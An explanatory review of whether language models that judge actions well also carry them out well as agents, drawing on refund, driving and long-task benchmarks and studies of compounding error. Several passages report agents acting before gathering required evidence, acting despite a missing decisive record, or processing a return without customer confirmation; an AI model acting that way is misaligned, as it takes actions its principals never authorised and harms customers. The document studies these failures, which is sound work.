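# Does a model that gives good advice also act well? Evidence from software agents, robots and driving

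## What separates giving advice from taking action?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text. At first a person read that text and decided what to do about it. Developers now also connect these models to software that sends emails, edits database records and moves money, so a model can either recommend an action or carry it out within the same task. Robots and self-driving cars raise the same issue, because describing the right manoeuvre is a different task from performing it. Much of the testing still concerns advice, so anyone deciding how much to delegate to a model would want to know whether skill at recommending actions is evidence of skill at carrying them out. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, sorted 14,767 papers that introduce or update tests for language models. The share with tests of systems that take actions rose from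 9.0% in the first eight months of 2024 to 28.3% in the same months of 2026, but 75.8% of the 2026 papers still had tests of submitted answers.

In advisory mode, a model recommends or judges an action, and a person or another system decides what to do and does it. In execution mode, the model carries out actions itself, without a person approving each one. For example, a customer might tell an online shop that it billed her twice for one order. In advisory mode, a clerk pastes the complaint, the two charges and the refund policy into a chat window and asks whether to refund. The model answers that the second charge is a duplicate and the shop should return the money. The clerk then issues the refund and writes to the customer. In execution mode, the complaint goes straight to the model, which has access to the payment system and issues the refund without a clerk checking it first.

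The judgement "this is a duplicate, refund it" is the same whether a model advises a clerk or issues the refund itself. But a model that acts must also do the rest of the clerk's work. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test suite built from tasks of this kind, and its refund example shows how much work that is. The model has to find facts about the right charge. Reading that charge C1 was for $49.99 establishes nothing about charge C2, even if C2 later proves to be for $49.99 as well. The model also has to check eligibility before issuing the refund, because otherwise the refund is right only by luck. Finally, it has to fill in exact arguments. "Refund the second charge" is good advice to a clerk who can see the screen, but a payment system needs an identifier and an amount.

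The model then has to take the result of its action into account. If the refund comes back with the reference R42, the message to the customer must quote R42. The model also has to know when to stop. If the charge is not a duplicate, it should investigate far enough to establish that and then issue no refund, which Lin and colleagues call "investigated non-action". An instant refusal fails their test. This is reasonable, because a model that refused every request would never issue a wrong refund but would be useless.

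The extra role also helps in some ways. A model that can query the payment system may find a fact the clerk forgot to paste.

### Four stages of automation

Engineers divided up this kind of work long before language models. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, sort the functions that a machine can take over into four classes: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. In the refund, these are looking up the charges, working out that they are the same purchase, choosing to refund, and issuing the refund. Designers can automate each one to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can sit at a different level on each. (The levels of autonomy that researchers now propose for AI agents are scales of a similar sort.)

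The adviser in the chat window performs the two middle functions. The clerk handled acquisition by pasting in the information, and also handles implementation. In execution mode, the model performs all four functions. The distinction between advising and acting is therefore coarse, and many real systems fall in between. For example, a chatbot that searches the shop's records before recommending anything performs three functions but is still an adviser. If an experiment compares a model given a complete file with one that must assemble the file and then act, it changes two functions at once, and either change could cause a drop in the score.

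Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A clerk who checks a system's recommendations has a different job from one who decides refunds herself, and she may do it less well. Their main criterion for choosing a level of automation is therefore its effect on human performance. The secondary criteria are how reliable the system is and how serious the consequences of its actions are. Once nobody checks each action, the choice presumably has to depend mostly on those two.

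### Agents, harnesses and trajectories

A model produces text, and ordinary software turns that text into an action, such as a refund. A tool call is a structured command by which the model reads from or changes an outside system. When the model's text contains one, the software runs the command, adds the result to the model's input, and lets the model continue. In an example from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the model writes a command that names a search tool and the query "quasi-complete local ring", and the software runs the literature search and returns the results. Some tool calls only read, while others write, meaning that they change something. In the simulated shop that *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses to test customer-service models, seven of the fifteen tools write to the database.

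An agent is a model that works in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The software around the model, called the harness, runs this loop and supplies tools, memory and instructions. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, the most popular definition is agent = model + harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single question and answer as the limiting case, an agent that may call its model only once and takes no external action.

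The equation implies that a score in execution mode measures the model together with its harness, the software it runs in. Lin and colleagues ran five models, each under two harnesses. GLM-5.2 succeeded on 35.4% of the 570 interactive cases under a harness that all five models shared, but on only 28.6% under ZCode, the harness associated with its own family. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better with its family's harness, at 57.9% against 53.5%. On a separate set of cases where the model only judged a proposed action, GLM-5.2 scored much higher under ZCode, at 97.7% against 77.9% under the shared harness. Any relation between how well a model advises and how well it acts therefore depends partly on the harness.

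A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome. A trajectory may end with the words "Your flight has been booked", while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An agent can also reach a correct outcome through a bad trajectory, for example by issuing the right refund without checking anything first. Yao and colleagues score agents mainly by comparing the final database with the one correct final state. They concede that an agent could violate policy by processing a return without the customer's confirmation and still pass. Lin and colleagues would fail an agent that issued the refund without checking. Two tests of nominally the same skill can therefore produce quite different success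 rates.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Driving research also distinguishes between open-loop and closed-loop tests. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines an open-loop test as one in which the model faces fixed scenarios and its actions do not affect future states. For example, the model sees a recording of a junction, proposes a path and receives a score, and the recording then continues with what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, the car goes where the model steers it, which determines what the model encounters next.

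*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, and a closed-loop one, Bench2Drive. NAVSIM scores a single four-second path while the other road users replay their recorded movements, whatever the system does. Bench2Drive runs whole routes in a simulator where the other cars react. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), open-loop tests score a system in situations that an expert got into, while closed-loop tests score it in situations that it gets itself into, where small errors can compound. The survey adds that open-loop tests often penalise a sound manoeuvre because the recorded driver chose a different one.

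Advice corresponds only roughly to open-loop testing, and action to closed-loop testing. Whether a model is advising or acting depends on who carries out the action, while the loop is a property of the test. An adviser can be in a closed loop, for example when a clerk follows its recommendation and comes back an hour later with the consequences. Most tests of advice are still open-loop (one question, one answer, one score), so a difference between advisory and execution scores may be due to the loop as much as to the model's role.

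### Accuracy and reliability

A person who takes advice can catch some of its errors before acting on it. Suppose a model gets 90% of refunds right. A clerk who reads each recommendation will notice some of the other 10%, and can ask again when an answer looks odd. In execution mode, no one reviews each decision this way, and errors can add up because a shop gets the same kind of request repeatedly.

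Yao and colleagues proposed a measure for this, pass^k (read "pass hat k"): the chance that a model succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, pass^k for that task is p multiplied by itself k times. At 90% per attempt, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. To estimate the measure from data, a tester runs a task n times, counts c successes, and works out what fraction of all possible sets of k runs contain nothing but successes:

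pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With nine successes in ten runs, 36 of the 45 possible pairs are clean, so pass^2 comes to 80%.

The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It rises with more attempts, while pass^k falls. At 90% per attempt, two tries give a pass@k of 99%. Anthropic recommends pass@k where one success is enough and pass^k where users need the same good result every time. Pass@k therefore roughly suits giving advice, and pass^k taking action. A clerk who asks for three recommendations can use the best one, provided she can tell which it is, but a shop can't issue three refunds and then keep only the best.

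The 43% figure assumes that every task is equally hard, but real tasks vary in difficulty. In 2024 Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts in the simulated shop. If every task had that success rate, the agent would succeed on all eight attempts 2% of the time. The measured figure was about 25%, which is what one would expect if the agent succeeds nearly every time on some tasks and almost never on others. In the extreme case, an agent that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth has both an accuracy and a pass^8 of 90%. For a shop considering autonomy, this agent is far better than one with the same average accuracy but a 10% chance of failing on any task, because the shop can keep the tenth task for a person.

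Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat repeatability as one part of reliability, along with robustness (whether performance holds up when someone rephrases the request or a tool breaks), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence tracks its success) and safety (how bad the failures are). They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times, and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy had climbed. They used just two benchmarks, one of them cut to 26 tasks because the rest contained errors, and they admit that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. Their argument about autonomy does not depend much on the exact numbers. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviewing its output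 can catch its failures, but still be unacceptable on its own.

### Three meanings of "predict"

"Good advice predicts good action" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another. To illustrate, we can imagine three models, each tested on the same 100 refund cases, both giving advice and taking action.

| Invented model | Correct as adviser | Correct as actor |
|---|---|---|
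| A | 90% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 40% |
| C | 70% | 30% |

Each of the three models scores 40 points lower at acting than at advising, so none does equally well in both roles. The better advisers are still the better actors, because both scores rank the models in the same order. A company choosing among the three could therefore use the advisory scores alone. It could also forecast a model's acting score by subtracting 40 from its advisory score, but only after someone had measured the gap on a few models. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes forecasting a model's score on an agent benchmark from forecasting which of two models will do better on it. For the first, it fits a formula to models whose scores on both kinds of test are already known, so a forecast can be accurate even when the gap is large.

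The remaining claim is that if model A advised correctly on a particular refund, it will also carry out that refund correctly. The table can't confirm this because it gives only totals. Of 100 cases, model A advised correctly on 90 and acted correctly on 50, so it could have done both correctly on anywhere from 40 to 50. If the overlap is 50, the chance of correct action is 56% when the advice was right and zero when it was wrong. If it is 45, the chance is 50% either way, and the advice carries no information about whether the model will act correctly. If it is 40, the model acted correctly on all ten cases it had misjudged and on only 44% of the others, which would be very strange but is consistent with the totals. A shop that plans to let a model act wherever its advice has been right is relying on this case-by-case agreement, which a ranking of models doesn't measure.

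The main research designs differ in which of these claims they can test. A matched comparison gives a model the same cases to advise on and to act on, so it can measure both the score gap and whether advice and action agree on each case. Lin and colleagues did this with 100 single-action cases. A correlation study compares many models' scores on question-and-answer tests with their scores on agent tests, as Song and colleagues did with 14 models. It can show whether the two sets of tests rank the models similarly, but not whether a model's advice and actions agree on a single case, because the tests contain different tasks. In a third design, a person carries out the model's plan. If the plan works for the person but fails when the model executes it, the weakness lies in execution, unless the person corrected the plan along the way.

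## Why can errors grow once a model acts on its own?

An adviser usually answers one question at a time, while an agent has to get through many steps to finish a task. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. (Pass^k uses the same multiplication, but for repeated attempts instead of the steps of one attempt.) Suppose a complicated refund takes 20 steps, all of which must be right. If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, a clerk who asks it about one step will usually get a correct answer, but an agent using it will complete only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of such refunds correctly.

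The 36% figure is too low if the agent can repair its mistakes. Let e be the chance of an error at each step, and r the chance that the agent notices the error and undoes it in time. The chance of an uncorrected error at each step is then e(1 − r), and the chance of finishing a task of n steps is roughly (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ. With e = 0.05 and r = 0.8, the agent has about an 82% chance of finishing a 20-step task (0.99²⁰), the same as if it made errors at 1% of steps and could not undo them.

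The value of r depends on the action as well as the model. An agent can rerun a mistyped search, but it may never get back money it sent to the wrong customer. Without a clerk to check each step, the agent also has to catch its own errors.

### Do steps fail independently?

Both formulas assume that each step has the same chance of error, regardless of what happened in earlier steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a similar assumption fits real data fairly well. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had run agents on 170 tasks and estimated how long each would take a human. A constant chance of failure per minute of human work fit the results about as well as METR's own curve did. Under this model, an agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If its half-life is one hour, it succeeds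 on a quarter of two-hour tasks, because doubling the length squares the chance of success. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concludes that the chance of failure probably falls as a task proceeds. If that were true within individual tasks, it would be good news for autonomy, since an agent that had got through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even when the error rate within each task stays constant. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on half of its tasks and 90% on the other half. It finishes about 47% of the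 20-step tasks. If every task had the same constant error rate, it would finish 22% of the 40-step tasks (47% squared). It actually finishes 34%, because nearly all the long tasks it completes are easy ones. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of the kind fitted to METR's data, however precisely measured, can't rule out even an error rate that rises within each task.

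Zhao also tested this directly by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a chain of simple sums that was either 24 or 48 steps long. The first 24 steps were the same in both versions. The model got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on its first 48 steps when the task continued to step 96. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to cause most of the drop. A tester who measured p on the short version and raised it to a higher power to predict results on the long one would have overestimated the model's success.

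### One mistake leads to unfamiliar situations

An agent's actions change the situations it faces next, so one mistake can make later mistakes more likely. The classic analysis comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

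Suppose a learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε, averaged over the situations the expert encounters. A test on recorded demonstrations measures this probability. The learner then acts on its own for T steps, each with a penalty of at most 1.

1. Until its first mistake, the learner has done what the expert would have done. It is still in the expert's kind of situation, so the measured error rate applies.
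2. Adding up the chances over T steps, the probability of at least one mistake is at most εT.
3. After a mistake, the learner may be somewhere that the demonstrations never went. The test gives no information about its error rate there. At worst it gets everything wrong from then on, which costs at most T.
4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most εT × T, or εT².

In a task with T = 50 steps and an error rate of ε = 0.01 per step, the chance of making any mistake is at most 50%. A mistake can lead to at most 50 errors, so the expected total is at most 25. If mistakes did not lead to further errors, the expected total would be 0.5.

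*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that some tasks do reach the bound. The 1% error rate is an average over steps, so a learner could have a 50% chance of error at the first step and none at the other 49. If an error at the first step makes every later step wrong too, this learner makes 25 mistakes on average. A learner that has a 1% chance of error at every step and can't recover from its first error would make about 11. One that always recovered immediately would make half a mistake on average. All three score 99% on the expert's situations.

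In most tests of advice, as in driving tests on recorded journeys, the model's answers don't affect what happens next. These tests measure how often the model errs in situations other people got into, but not how well it handles problems caused by its own mistakes.

### Training on the learner's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also proposed a remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert first performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording. Then the learner performs the task, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

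In Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, a learner that trained only on an expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all alike and included no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., plain imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the demonstrations never showed Mario right next to one.

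DAgger makes the extra loss grow in proportion to T, instead of T², if an expert could recover quickly from any single wrong action. Let ε now be the error rate on the learner's own situations, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The extra loss is then at most uTε. If an expert could always put things right within a few steps, u is small. With u = 3, the bound for our 50-step task is 1.5. But if a wrong action does damage that even an expert can't repair, u can be as large as T, and the bound grows with T² again. Practice on its own mistakes can teach a system what to do in unfamiliar situations, but it can't make an irreversible action reversible. A shop can make refunds reversible, for example by holding each one for a day before the money leaves.

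Language-model agents also drift away from the experts they imitate. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, compared student and expert models as they fixed software bugs, and found that their trajectories grew further apart as the work went on. They then let the student start each task, handed over to the expert at a random turn, and trained the student on the expert's turns. In one case the student spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug before the expert took over and fixed it. For two sizes of model, this training raised success rates by a relative 14% and 13% over plain imitation.

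In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with a version of DAgger. The models solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, useful but modest gains of 3.9 and 3.6 points over the best alternative training method. The quadratic bound applies less directly to the leading models, because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own attempts. Li and colleagues note that this method already exposes a model to situations that its own actions create.

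### Execution with the plan supplied

When an agent fails at a long task, it may have planned badly or carried out a good plan badly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ruled out bad planning by giving models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn it was given a word, and it only had to look up the number and add it to a running total.

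All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half the runs to contain a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns therefore fell as the task went on. Old errors left in the total don't fully explain this fall, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even to a wrong total.

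Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell because the conversation grew longer or because the model was reacting to its own earlier errors. They rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a completely correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at that turn, so length alone reduced their accuracy very little. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because training teaches a language model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

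These models answered without reasoning first. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the Qwen3 models less likely to continue a pattern of errors, or that they relied less on earlier answers because they worked out each turn afresh. Telling models to recheck their previous totals worked much less well. The checks took up context, and some contained new arithmetic errors.

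Keeping a running sum is very different from real work. It involves no tools that return error messages, and the scoring gives no credit for correcting a mistake later. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures from more realistic agent tests. They judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). They acknowledge that deciding which steps in such tasks count as wrong is partly subjective.

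### Small gains per step

The arithmetic that makes long tasks hard also makes small improvements valuable, and this is the main lesson that Sinha and colleagues draw. If errors are independent and the model never corrects them, the longest task that it completes with probability s has about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For a 50% chance of success, 99% accuracy per step allows about 69 steps, 99.5% allows 138, and 99.9% allows 693. On a test of single questions, the move from 99% to 99.5% would look like the tail end of progress, but it doubles the length of task that the model can handle.

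Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add within a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Among the models from 2025 that they tested, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. According to the formula, these correspond to about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step. Such a difference would hardly matter when choosing an adviser, but it lets GPT-5 work through a list five times as long. DeepSeek-V3, which did not reason first, could add only a handful of numbers, while its reasoning counterpart R1 got past 100.

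Execution has improved further since then, at least in mathematical work with a sound plan. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) gives models a sketch of the solution and leaves them to carry it out. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 162 of 171 trials within one block of reasoning and in 168 within eight. Successes for Anthropic's Opus rose from 113 to 153, so extra reasoning helped most where execution was still weak.

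On other kinds of work, the newest models still do worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code that runs a simulated 3D world through a series of stages. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, and the same was true of Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness. GPT-6 Astra's score fell least when it ran in Codex CLI, a different harness. A constant error rate would also lower scores on longer sequences, so these results are not evidence that earlier errors led to later ones.

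### Noticing and undoing errors

Reasoning also probably doesn't cure self-conditioning in general. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts into the context of 11 models across 8 reasoning tasks, and performance dropped by 10–20%. The new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors. Neither outside feedback nor a successful self-check fully removed the effect. The results may differ from those on the running sum because a model retrying a problem has good reason to look at its earlier attempt, whereas a model adding a new number needs only the total.

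Clearing away the history is not always wise either. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, which turns a text into a fixed-length code, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to call them in order and carry four large numbers from one call to the next. On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct, or 62%. With 99% accuracy per step, the formula pⁿ would give only 14%. However, another 71 runs never produced an answer, and counting them all as failures lowers the success rate to 20%, though some were aborted development runs. The success rate collapsed when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context.

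Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured recovery more directly. Qwen3-8B, answering without prior reasoning, kept a ledger for 400 steps in each of 20 runs, and each entry included a counter that went up by one. The model made no counting errors in the 8,000 steps. In a follow-up, Serval changed one of the model's past entries so that the counter was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When Serval added a reminder of the last correct value before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps. In the recovery formula, r was zero without the reminder and close to one with it. The original runs could not show this because they contained no errors to recover from.

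Breaking up a task can also limit how far errors grow. *LEAD* (2026) reports that models execute long puzzles more reliably when each step is isolated from the rest, but total isolation removes the context a model needs to spot an error. Its method therefore predicts a few steps ahead and combines overlapping predictions before committing to a step.

According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), models correct themselves poorly when they rely on their own judgement and better when they can check against something external. The survey also discusses the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are especially bad at finding. If so, the share of errors a model catches (r) could fall as its error rate (e) falls. For example, a model that cut its error rate from 5% to 2%, but caught only 50% of its errors instead of 80%, would still leave uncorrected errors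 in 1% of its steps.

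## Posed the same case both ways, do models act as well as they judge?

Errors can build up over long tasks, but models can also do much worse at acting than at judging when a task needs only one action. The most detailed evidence comes from SafeActBench, the test suite that includes the duplicate refund case described earlier. Lin and colleagues wrote its 656 cases, which cover customer service, engineering, legal and financial work, research assistance, smart homes and healthcare. In 86 cases, the model only judges whether a proposed action should go ahead. In the other 570, it has to look up the facts itself and then act, or find out why it should not.

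Lin and colleagues ran five models on every case, three times in each of two harnesses. The table gives success rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each in its developer's own harness, and the range across all ten model-harness pairings.

| What the model must do | Cases | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | All ten pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a proposed action | 86 | 97.7% | 96.5% | 77.9–97.7% |
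| Investigate, then take no action | 175 | 63.4% | 65.7% | 34.3–72.6% |
| Investigate, then take one action | 131 | 60.3% | 52.7% | 31.3–61.1% |
| Carry out a chain of actions | 132 | 60.6% | 58.3% | 12.1–65.2% |
| Carry out a branching set of actions | 132 | 65.9% | 64.4% | 34.1–65.9% |

A program scores each interactive run. It keeps a ledger of the facts the model has read and the record each one came from. Whenever the model acts, the program checks that the ledger already holds every fact the action depends on, and that those facts concern the right customer, charge or device. It also checks the tool, the target, the exact arguments and the order of any later actions. A single failed check fails the whole case, and each type of interactive case needs about six or seven look-ups on average.

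This is a strict standard, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 40% of refunds go wrong. One case involved a request to backdate a refund without proof that the customer had cancelled. Claude Opus 5 looked up everything it needed and issued no refund, but failed the case because it labelled the outcome "block" instead of "defer".

The scoring program's verdicts on what counts as enough evidence do at least match people's. Human reviewers checked 300 actions by the models and disagreed with the program on five. In a separate exercise, two reviewers worked out for themselves which facts an action required in 120 of the cases, before seeing the official list. They agreed with each other on about 93% of the requirements.

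### One hundred cases in both modes

The table's rows contain different cases, so the interactive ones may simply be harder. To rule this out, Lin and colleagues posed 100 of the single-action cases both ways. As a judge, the model received a complete file of evidence and a proposed action, and had to decide whether the rules permitted the action. As an actor, it received the original task and had to collect the evidence, work out the action and submit it.

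In the harness that all five models shared, DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged 95 of the cases correctly but carried out only 52. GLM-5.2 judged 97 correctly and carried out 28. In ZCode, its own family's harness, GLM-5.2 judged 99 correctly and carried out 33. The gap between judging and acting ranged from 43 to 69 percentage points across these results.

These figures are much weaker evidence on whether judging a case correctly predicts success on it, because there were hardly any wrong judgements to compare with. GLM-5.2 in ZCode succeeded on 33% of all the cases, and on 32% or 33% of those it had judged correctly. If a company had let the model act only on the cases it judged correctly, the model would have acted on almost all of them and failed about two times in three.

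The comparison has serious limits. It covers only three pairings of model and harness, none of which includes the strongest models in the study. All 100 proposed actions were valid, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100% as a judge. To check for this, Lin and colleagues gave each pairing another 24 proposals that contained a wrong argument. All three pairings rejected every one, so the models were clearly reading the proposals, but these extra cases don't test whether a model would notice missing evidence.

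The comparison also changes two things at once, because only the judge starts with a finished file and a finished proposal.

### The same proposal, with and without a file

Lin and colleagues also ran a more even comparison, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They made three versions of each of 33 single-action tasks. In the first, the proposed action was right and the correct answer was to allow it. In the second, the action had a plausible but wrong argument and the correct answer was to block it. In the third, a decisive record was missing and the correct answer was to defer. A model that approved everything would therefore score 33%. The model received the proposed action in both modes. As a judge it also received the relevant records, but in the interactive mode it had to find them.

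| Model and harness | Given the records | Finding the records | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 100.0% | 94.9% | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, shared harness | 94.9% | 72.7% | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 99.0% | 93.9% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, shared harness | 97.0% | 90.9% | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, own harness | 93.1% | 85.1% | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, shared harness | 90.1% | 79.0% | 11.1 |
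| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 94.9% | 81.8% | 13.1 |
| GLM-5.2, shared harness | 73.7% | 83.8% | −10.1 |

(The fifth model, Qwen3.8-Flash, is absent because technical failures left too few complete cases.)

The two most unusual results probably reflect formatting more than judgement. In the shared harness, Claude Opus 5 gave 24 answers in an invalid format when it had to find the records, compared with 5 when it already had them. Those 19 extra invalid answers could account for most of its 22-point gap. GLM-5.2 did the opposite, giving 23 invalid answers as a judge and one in the interactive mode. The other six pairings had gaps of 5 to 13 points.

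That is far smaller than the 43- to 69-point gap on the 100 cases. For GLM-5.2 in ZCode, the gap shrank from 66 points to 13. One possible reason is that the model no longer had to construct the action. Another is that Lin and colleagues scored only its decision here, without checking that it had first gathered every required fact.

This comparison may be somewhat reassuring to a company deciding how to use a strong model. If another system drafts the refund and the model only has to look up the facts and decide, the model does nearly as well as it would with a complete file. Neither Claude Opus 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol is its developer's newest model, so the gap may be even smaller today.

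The judge in these tests also had unusually good information, because the researchers had selected the records that mattered. A judge with less information may do better if it can act. In *Solver to System* (2026), models judged from program code whether a scientific simulation was physically valid. They could then take up to six actions, such as changing the simulator or running a diagnostic, and revise their answer. Gemini 2.5 without extended reasoning raised its score by 9.3 percentage points. Gemini 3.7, which had scored 93% from the code alone, gained 1.9 points.

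### Acting before the evidence is complete

When a SafeActBench case called for one action, the most common fault was acting too soon. In 37% to 67% of the runs where a model tried to act, depending on the pairing, it did so before finishing the required investigation. When a model finished the investigation first, it usually got the action right. Nine of the ten pairings then succeeded at least 93% of the time, and the tenth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the shared harness, succeeded 83% of the time.

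A few failures did come after a full investigation. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol had to submit a filtered bibliography and read that its identifier was "cites_filtered_v3", but submitted "cset_filtered_61". "Submit the filtered bibliography" would have been good advice to a researcher. Such slips were rare here, but *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) reports that on other tests even GPT-6.1 sometimes gets all the facts right and still chooses the wrong action.

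The 93% success rate in runs with a complete investigation doesn't show that models would do as well if someone made them investigate properly, because those runs may have been the easier ones. Lin and colleagues have some evidence on this from a supplementary trial, in which software made the model list its open questions before acting, look for the answers and cite the evidence for its decision. On single actions, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 52.7% to 74.0% and Qwen3.8-Flash from 58.8% to 78.6%, large gains that still left both well below 93%. Claude Opus 5 gained about 6 points, while GLM-5.2 lost almost 5.

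But the same software lowered scores on branching sets of actions, where GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 64.4% to 32.6% and Claude Opus 5 from 65.9% to 39.4%. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs under the new software never finished, which may have contributed to its fall. Still, a procedure that makes a model more careful about one action evidently doesn't necessarily help it with several.

Tasks with several actions can also end half done. In 10% to 33% of these runs, depending on the pairing and the type of task, the model took at least one action but failed to complete the workflow correctly. For example, Claude Opus 5 submitted a compliance report, archived the receipt and created a reminder for the deadline. It then tried to close the filing without reading the legal rule that governed it, and the simulator rejected the attempt. Someone may then have to work out which steps have already been completed.

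In the part of SafeActBench where the right course was to do nothing, the most common failure was to stop investigating too early, which models did in 22% to 63% of runs. Models issued no wrong refunds in these runs, so a low score on this part indicates poor diligence more than danger.

### What happens when a record is missing

Acting early might be harmless if the model would have stopped after finding something wrong. Lin and colleagues tested this on 43 single-action cases by making one decisive record unavailable. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in its own family's harness.

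The models acted less often than before, by 37 to 45 percentage points, but they still acted in about half of the runs. In the refund example, acting would mean returning the money without being able to see whether the charge was eligible.

Of the 66 runs in which a model acted despite the missing record, 65 included a call to the tool that should have supplied it. The logs don't show whether the model requested that exact record, or whether it learned that the record was missing before it acted.

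In 22 of the cases, Lin and colleagues also changed a record so that it contradicted the action, which cut the rate of action by 55 to 70 points. These models therefore seem to hold back more reliably when evidence contradicts an action than when supporting evidence is missing, although the comparison is rough because fewer cases had a contradictory version.

Lin and colleagues then varied what they told the models about the gap. A general warning that missing evidence does not imply safety barely helped. DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted in 21 of the 43 cases instead of 23, and GLM-5.2 acted in 20 with or without the warning. Surprisingly, a false reassurance helped much more. When the requester claimed that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, the three models acted in only 6, 10 and 6 cases. The claim may have drawn their attention to the gap, or it may have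 looked suspicious.

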